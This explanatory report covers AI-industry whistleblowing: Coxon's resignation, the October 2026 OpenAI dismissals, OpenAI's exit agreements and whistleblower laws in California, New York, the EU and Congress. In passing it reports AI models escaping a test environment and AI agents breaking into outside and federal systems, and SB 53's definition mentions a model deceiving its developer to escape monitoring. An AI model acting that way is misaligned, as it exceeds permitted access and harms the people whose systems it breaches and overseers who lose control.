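Staff who stayed also spoke up together. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, employees of several frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Lichtenberg counted more than 1,100 signatures and Fortune (2026) more than 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Fortune linked later pauses in training at both companies partly to growing concern among staff, although the break-ins alone gave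 them a strong reason to pause.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pre-training. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that he was leaving the industry. The post had more than 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that it reached more than 100 million people, but a view count can count the same person more than once.

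According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that competition would eventually force it to cut corners. Because he was predicting a failure rather than reporting one, an investigator would have had little to look for in the company's files.

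His finances made the warning more credible. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of the shares that were part of his pay. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong about the risk.

Several colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their support showed that his fears were not unusual among safety researchers. However, Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and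 The Next Web noted that many serious researchers put the risk much lower.

Lichtenberg attributed much of the post's reach to timing. By September 2026 the American public had turned against data centres, with at least 71 per cent opposed to one in their area, so a warning about the AI industry found a large audience. He also pointed to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's warning is no more likely to be right because its audience was roughly a hundred times the size of Sharma's.

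The next prominent resignation came within a month. David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that the company's culture was "broken". He argued that AI developers should be as careful as operators of nuclear power plants, according to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company kept its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and pointed to a pause in training its most advanced ones. This appears to be the pause that OpenAI later dated from 20 September to 1 October. If so, it ended before the essay came out, so the essay cannot have caused it, although Robinson may have argued for such caution while he still worked there.

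### From attention to law

Politicians responded to Coxon within two days. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff, because it included legislators who rarely took part in these debates. But a senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

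Many of the bills that legislators then promoted already existed. Cruz said he was working on one with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who had told reporters in July that he had been drafting it "for quite a while". The FRONTIER Act, a proposal to regulate the largest AI developers, dated from 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a new bill, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and a House colleague was privately urging Democratic leaders to create one.

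A week after the post, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who are from opposing parties, asked for a vote on their existing bill to evaluate AI systems. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they gave the recent break-ins by AI agents as the reason for urgency. Staff warnings had revived interest in bills like theirs, but the break-ins gave legislators an argument that did not depend on anyone's prediction.

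None of this led to a quick vote. The House had only a few working days left before a six-week recess, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that it would not act before the break. President Donald Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. By 15 September, three senators had bills or were planning them, but none had a timetable, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

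New York City's council gave Coxon a more formal hearing. In late September, council members were preparing a package of AI bills (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*) and had called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other AI company leaders to testify. The speaker, Julie Menin, also invited Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI", she said in a statement (quoted in Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Her statement gives whistleblowers too much credit, since OpenAI and Anthropic had announced some of the summer's break-ins themselves.

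OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the hearing only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The companies planned to send policy staff and, in Anthropic's case, the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not answered its requests, but Menin's spokesperson did not expect the company to send anyone.

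The hearing took place on 5 October. The city described it as the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public record kept by the local civic technology group BetaNYC, shows that the hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers. The council could therefore question company representatives and their critics on the same day, which Coxon could not have arranged by posting on X.

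One of the bills, which Menin sponsored, would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties the city recovers from AI companies, much as Beri and Baker recommend. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in written testimony published on 26 October, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026). It argued that whistleblower bounties, on top of private lawsuits, civil fines and possible criminal penalties, would create "substantial litigation risk and uncertainty" for businesses. The Chamber also asked whether the city needed its own rules when New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI. The governor signed that law in December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned. The city's package was still a proposal when the Chamber wrote.

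Congress had still only proposed legislation by 4 December, but the proposals had become stronger. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place, although its sponsors had presented the July version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

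The White House moved faster than Congress. Its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the companies comply, this will change in practice how outsiders check their work, although a later administration could drop the requirement more easily than it could repeal a law. Coxon's post may have helped make the demand politically possible. But by then AI agents had also broken into the systems of several federal agencies, which gave the government a separate reason to act.

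## What do employees risk by speaking up?

An employee at a frontier developer who warns about a model may lose their job, shares worth a lot of money and, in some cases, the right to stay in the country. Several former OpenAI employees say the company dismissed them in retaliation for raising concerns. OpenAI says it dismissed them for other reasons.

### Job, shares and visa

Employees at frontier developers receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which they earn gradually. Shares an employee has earned are vested, and the rest are unvested. Many contracts set a "cliff", a date before which nothing vests. Suppose an engineer is due $4 million in shares over four years, with a quarter vesting after twelve months and the rest vesting monthly. If the company dismisses her after eleven months, she gets no shares. If it dismisses her after thirteen months, she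 keeps about $1.1 million in shares and loses the rest.

Foreign staff can also lose their right to stay in the country. An engineer who works in the United States on an H-1B visa for skilled workers generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. A legal dispute over her dismissal could last much longer. Litigants in the United States also usually pay their own lawyers, even when they win, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise.

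Few companies train frontier models, so a researcher with a reputation for leaking has few similar employers to choose from. Most of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and most of the named employees in the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues alleged similar treatment. But both studies cover people whose complaints became public. They leave out employees whose managers welcomed a report and fixed the problem, so an ordinary internal report is probably less risky than these studies suggest.

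### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave a company. In 2024, however, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their vested shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to build advanced AI responsibly. In a later statement, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign an agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his stake was worth nearly $2 million and that the agreement would have bound him for life. He and his wife decided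 that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he refused to sign.

Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI threatened to reclaim pay that Kokotajlo had already earned. The agreement would also have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.

In May 2024 the news site Vox published documents and emails about the practice. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company promised to change its policy. By early June it was removing some of the harsher language from its agreements, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo welcomed the promise but complained that OpenAI had acted only under public pressure, and that leaders who had approved the policy claimed not to have known about it. His refusal had protected his own right to speak, but his former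 colleagues did not benefit until Vox published the documents.

In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). A letter published by Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices.

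### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law did little for them, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the dangers they feared were legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

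1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let these people take concerns about risks to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
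4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter's fourth principle was the most controversial. The signatories accepted that employees should not release secrets unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until one did. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that this would in effect let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which he called "obviously crazy". The principle was narrower than that, but the letter did not define an adequate process, so employees would often have had to decide for themselves whether one existed.

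All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about. The anonymous signatures suggest that some staff feared retaliation, although four people were a small fraction of OpenAI's workforce.

Platformer found the accusations thin. The only specific complaint that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made in a New York Times article that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later wrote to Altman that Microsoft had reversed its denial. Microsoft had tested the model in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

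OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met only part of the second principle, because the signatories had also asked for a way to reach regulators and an independent body.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and a safety executive

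Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He later gave his side on a podcast, which thezvi summarised.

Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says that human resources gave him an official warning for this, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

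The alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers about six months earlier. He says he removed the confidential parts first. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a person can) in 2027 or 2028, which he says was already the team's public position. It also complained that he was not forthcoming about who received the document. He says he could not remember, and that anyone could have looked it up. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and disputed his description of the company's security.

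Even if OpenAI had a hidden motive, it may not have been the memo. When the board removed Altman in November 2023, Aschenbrenner declined to sign the staff letter calling for the directors to resign, and he says investigators later asked about his loyalty during that episode. He lost his job just before his equity, worth close to $1 million, was due to start vesting, whereas Kokotajlo's had already vested. OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

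In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI would also find it hard to prove publicly that this one was not, because the evidence might identify the male employee and expose a confidential complaint.

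### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the breach. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

A month earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model, describing a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account of what followed. In September the company's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones,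 and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The team suspected them of passing details of OpenAI's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It found chats with him that were set to delete messages automatically.

OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving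 a number of violations, but it did not describe any of them or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a more specific reason. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

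On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety committee and two advisory groups. They denied being The Information's source and said the article had damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that people cannot monitor. Balesni had discussed this project with board members and senior executives. They wrote that he had kept his managers informed and had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

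Wang said OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's emails kept appearing among her own. By her account, she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Both could be partly right if a general ban on sharing secrets was clear but nobody had settled how much METR could see. Similarly, Balesni and the security team may have disagreed about which details in his redacted documents were sensitive.

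The Signal chats are also ambiguous. An employee might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or as a routine privacy measure. Either way, the deleted messages can no longer support OpenAI's suspicions or clear the researchers.

The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) accused OpenAI of contradicting itself. On 12 September, Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Two days before the dismissals, the company's president had signed a White House accord that committed AI developers to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company can share information through an approved channel and forbid private ones without contradicting itself. But if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he used the approved channel, other employees who work with auditors have good reason to tell them as little as possible.

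In their letter, Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to avoid making its models any harder to monitor. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. If people could now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman and asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, as Constantin reported, and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies.

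At the end of October, OpenAI had not said which message or document broke which rule, and nobody had publicly identified The Information's source. There were also rumours inside the company that the researchers had shared a memo meant for the board. The three say that OpenAI never raised this with them and that they believe the accusation rests on a mistaken assumption.

### The case for confidentiality

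Frontier developers have strong safety reasons to keep secrets. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. Stolen research methods can help a rival catch up, which leaves the leading company less time for testing before it feels pressure to launch. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails can help attackers until engineers fix the flaw. Aschenbrenner wrote his memo because he thought OpenAI did not protect its secrets well enough.

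Soon afterwards, on 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Justice Department accuses him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to its announcement, reposted as *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (CFW, 2026). Staff found the device on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Prosecutors allege that executives used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities, according to *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026). These are allegations, and they don't implicate the three researchers. But a security team that has to guard against spying can't assume that an employee's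 secret chats are harmless.

Achiam also wrote that AI company staff had long been free to discuss the risk of catastrophe in public, and that their leaders had supported this on the understanding that nobody would share confidential information. If safety researchers break that trust by leaking, managers may keep them out of sensitive meetings or hire fewer of them. A leak that exposes one danger could therefore make it harder for safety staff to notice later ones. However, thezvi doubted that leaking was the only thing that could get an employee into trouble.

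A large company also has to worry about its least careful employee. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 people know a dangerous secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the public needs to hear it. If they decide independently, at least one will almost certainly publish it, even though about 99 per cent of them would judge correctly. A company might therefore refuse to leave such decisions to individual conscience.

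These arguments are strongest for weights, model designs and unfixed flaws. They are much weaker for the fact that a company skipped a safety test, which is of little use to a thief but matters a great deal to the public. The same document may contain both kinds of information. An employee can sometimes remove the dangerous details, but Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they did this, and both lost their jobs.

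### Why outsiders can rarely tell retaliation from discipline

An outsider can't tell whether a dismissal was retaliation without knowing why the managers decided on it, and they may have had more than one reason. An employee can break a real rule and still be fired mainly because executives were tired of their criticism.

The best test for retaliation is how the company treated other people who did the same thing. If 40 employees sent redacted documents to outside researchers and the company dismissed only the two who had criticised its safety work, that would suggest retaliation even if all 40 had broken the rule. Aschenbrenner offers some evidence of this kind, saying that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that his outside conversations were normal at OpenAI. But only the company has the records needed for a full comparison, and it may be unable to release them without exposing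 other employees or the secrets it is trying to protect.

The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. A safety researcher who raises a concern every month will always have raised one shortly before losing their job, whatever the cause. A company's silence doesn't settle the matter either, because lawyers would probably advise it to say little about a dismissal whether it was fair or not.

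Employees who stay at the company face the same uncertainty, and it can discourage them from speaking up even if every dismissal was justified. Suppose an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that she would be dismissed for raising a warning. Her expected loss is $40,000 in shares. If a colleague's unexplained dismissal raises her estimate to 10 per cent, her expected loss rises to $200,000, although the company may be no more likely to punish her than before. She also has to consider that nobody may act on her warning.

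Unclear rules have a similar effect. An engineer who is unsure what she may tell an auditor will probably leave out anything doubtful, including things she may have been allowed to share. Wang warned her former colleagues that "you could be next, without being told why". Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what was appropriate to publish.

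Wang and Kokotajlo had both fallen out with OpenAI. Nobody can count the warnings that employees decided not to give. More than two dozen people still spoke to Mills about dangerous models at OpenAI and Anthropic the month after the October dismissals, but they spoke anonymously.

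## Which disclosures do the law and company policies protect?

Employees risk less by giving a warning when the law forbids their company to punish them for it. However, as the Right to Warn signatories complained, ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and many AI dangers don't involve any.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the danger of the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body, it is unclear whether American law would have protected that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's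 *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A Google DeepMind researcher could try to use that law, because Alphabet is listed, but she would have to link the danger to something Alphabet had hidden from its shareholders.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers all employees based in the state, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a law or regulation and who report this to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for most safety researchers. But it doesn't protect reports about a danger that breaks no law.

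### California's SB 53

The California Legislature narrowed this gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act and took effect on 1 January 2026. The act protects some reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. It also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, so staff have more violations to report.

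The new protections in SB 53 apply to "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A researcher on a safety team almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and only occasionally looks into a safety problem may not. The law doesn't mention former employees, and according to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

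A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". She does not have to be right, but the threshold for a catastrophe is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

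- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

If an engineer expects an AI agent to break into a payment company and do $200 million of damage without injuring anyone, this part of SB 53 does not protect her warning unless she has reason to fear something much worse. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as from a chatbot that endangers one user at a time, however many people it harms in total.

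The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists and independent evaluators. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must report critical safety incidents to that office and members of the public may too. An employee who reported to it would have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection, and so would need to suspect a violation.

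Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must send her monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. A manager therefore can't lawfully keep such a report from the board for long. But the directors have no duty to agree with it, and a quarterly update could reach them too late to stop a dangerous test planned for the next week.

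SB 53 bars developers from adopting any rule or contract that stops covered employees from making protected reports. If a company punishes an employee for making one, she can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons independent of the report. This gives the company a reason to produce internal records that outsiders normally can't see.

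A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider whether punishing the employee would discourage other staff from speaking up. The company cannot suspend such an order by appealing, although it can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. The Act's fines of up to $1 million are for breaches of its publication and reporting duties. Its whistleblower chapter sets no fine for retaliation and does not cover lost shares.

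It is too early to tell how much staff use these provisions. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. The employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, so even a well-founded warning may not become public.

### New York's older law covers more

The original version of New York's RAISE Act included similar protections for employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. Legislators removed that section in amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The removal made the Act less like California's law, although most of the amendments brought the two closer. The amended Act takes effect on 1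 January 2027.

Staff in New York can still use an older law that isn't specific to AI. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, published by the New York State Senate, protects an employee who reports something she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She doesn't need to suspect a breach of the law, and there is no minimum number of deaths. She can report to a supervisor or a public body, and can also refuse to take part in the activity. Before going to a public body, she normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The law waives this condition in some cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious.

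As written, New York's general law protects more warnings about AI than California's specialised one. A court would still have to decide whether a forecast of how a model might behave counts as a "specific" danger.

### The European Union

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, privacy and network security. It covers far more people than SB 53 does: employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants and former workers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report.

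Under the Directive, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. Breaches include conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules, and violations that have not happened yet but very probably will. This makes the Directive more useful for AI warnings than a law that covers only past violations, but the whistleblower still has to connect the danger to a rule.

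The Directive's procedures are also more detailed. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. An employee can also go straight to the authorities. She can go public if her report doesn't lead to appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also go public if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little.

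Under the Directive, once the employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the company must justify what it did. In California she would first have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The Directive also overrides confidentiality agreements and trade secrecy where she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

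Until August 2026, it was uncertain how far these protections applied to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had said they would not automatically cover reports of breaches of the Act before 2 August, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU's AI Office and national authorities also began enforcing the Act on that date, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity, which would breach the Act. They warn that some countries may be slow to update their own laws, and they say it is unclear whether the protection extends to risks that come only from using a model inside the company. The strongest models at frontier developers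 may pose this kind of risk.

The AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a company that the Office oversees can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Office has committed to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 whether it has authority over the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

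AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying details. AIWI had advised the Office on the tool and said it could not verify how well these safeguards worked in practice. The tool also accepts reports from people outside the EU, so an engineer in San Francisco could use it. But if her contract is under Californian law, the Directive would not protect her from dismissal, and she would have to depend on the Office keeping her name secret.

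The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives some further protection. Companies that signed it promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks from their models, which include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The promise applies even if no law has been broken. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories, while Meta declined to sign. But the companies made this promise to regulators, and a dismissed employee may not be able to enforce it in court.

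Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where EU law no longer applies. The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive, which casts doubt on Transformer's suggestion that many of the Directive's protections remain valid there. British staff rely mainly on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act covers a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law, and in limited circumstances it protects disclosures to the press.

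### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. The act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety.

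They could report anything they reasonably believed to be a violation of federal law, a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. Aschenbrenner says he warned OpenAI's board about a lapse of this kind. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and anyone else at the company with authority to act, but not reports to the press.

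An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and request a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her to settle the dispute in arbitration, a private process outside the courts.

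As of May 2026, the bill's last recorded action was its referral to a Senate committee a year earlier, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In June, Grassley and a Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote, and in August they were still urging Congress to improve the text. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions.

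Most of the proposed improvements come from people who support the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. The phrase is also poorly suited to early warnings, which employees often give before the company has had time to respond. It may still have a sensible purpose, since a company that has already fixed a problem deserves less blame.

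They also want to protect people who test models for outside organisations. An evaluator may notice that a developer published only the flattering results, but evaluators are usually neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so protections limited to those groups would exclude them. Congress has had to fix this sort of gap before. In 2010, senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary and not for the listed company.

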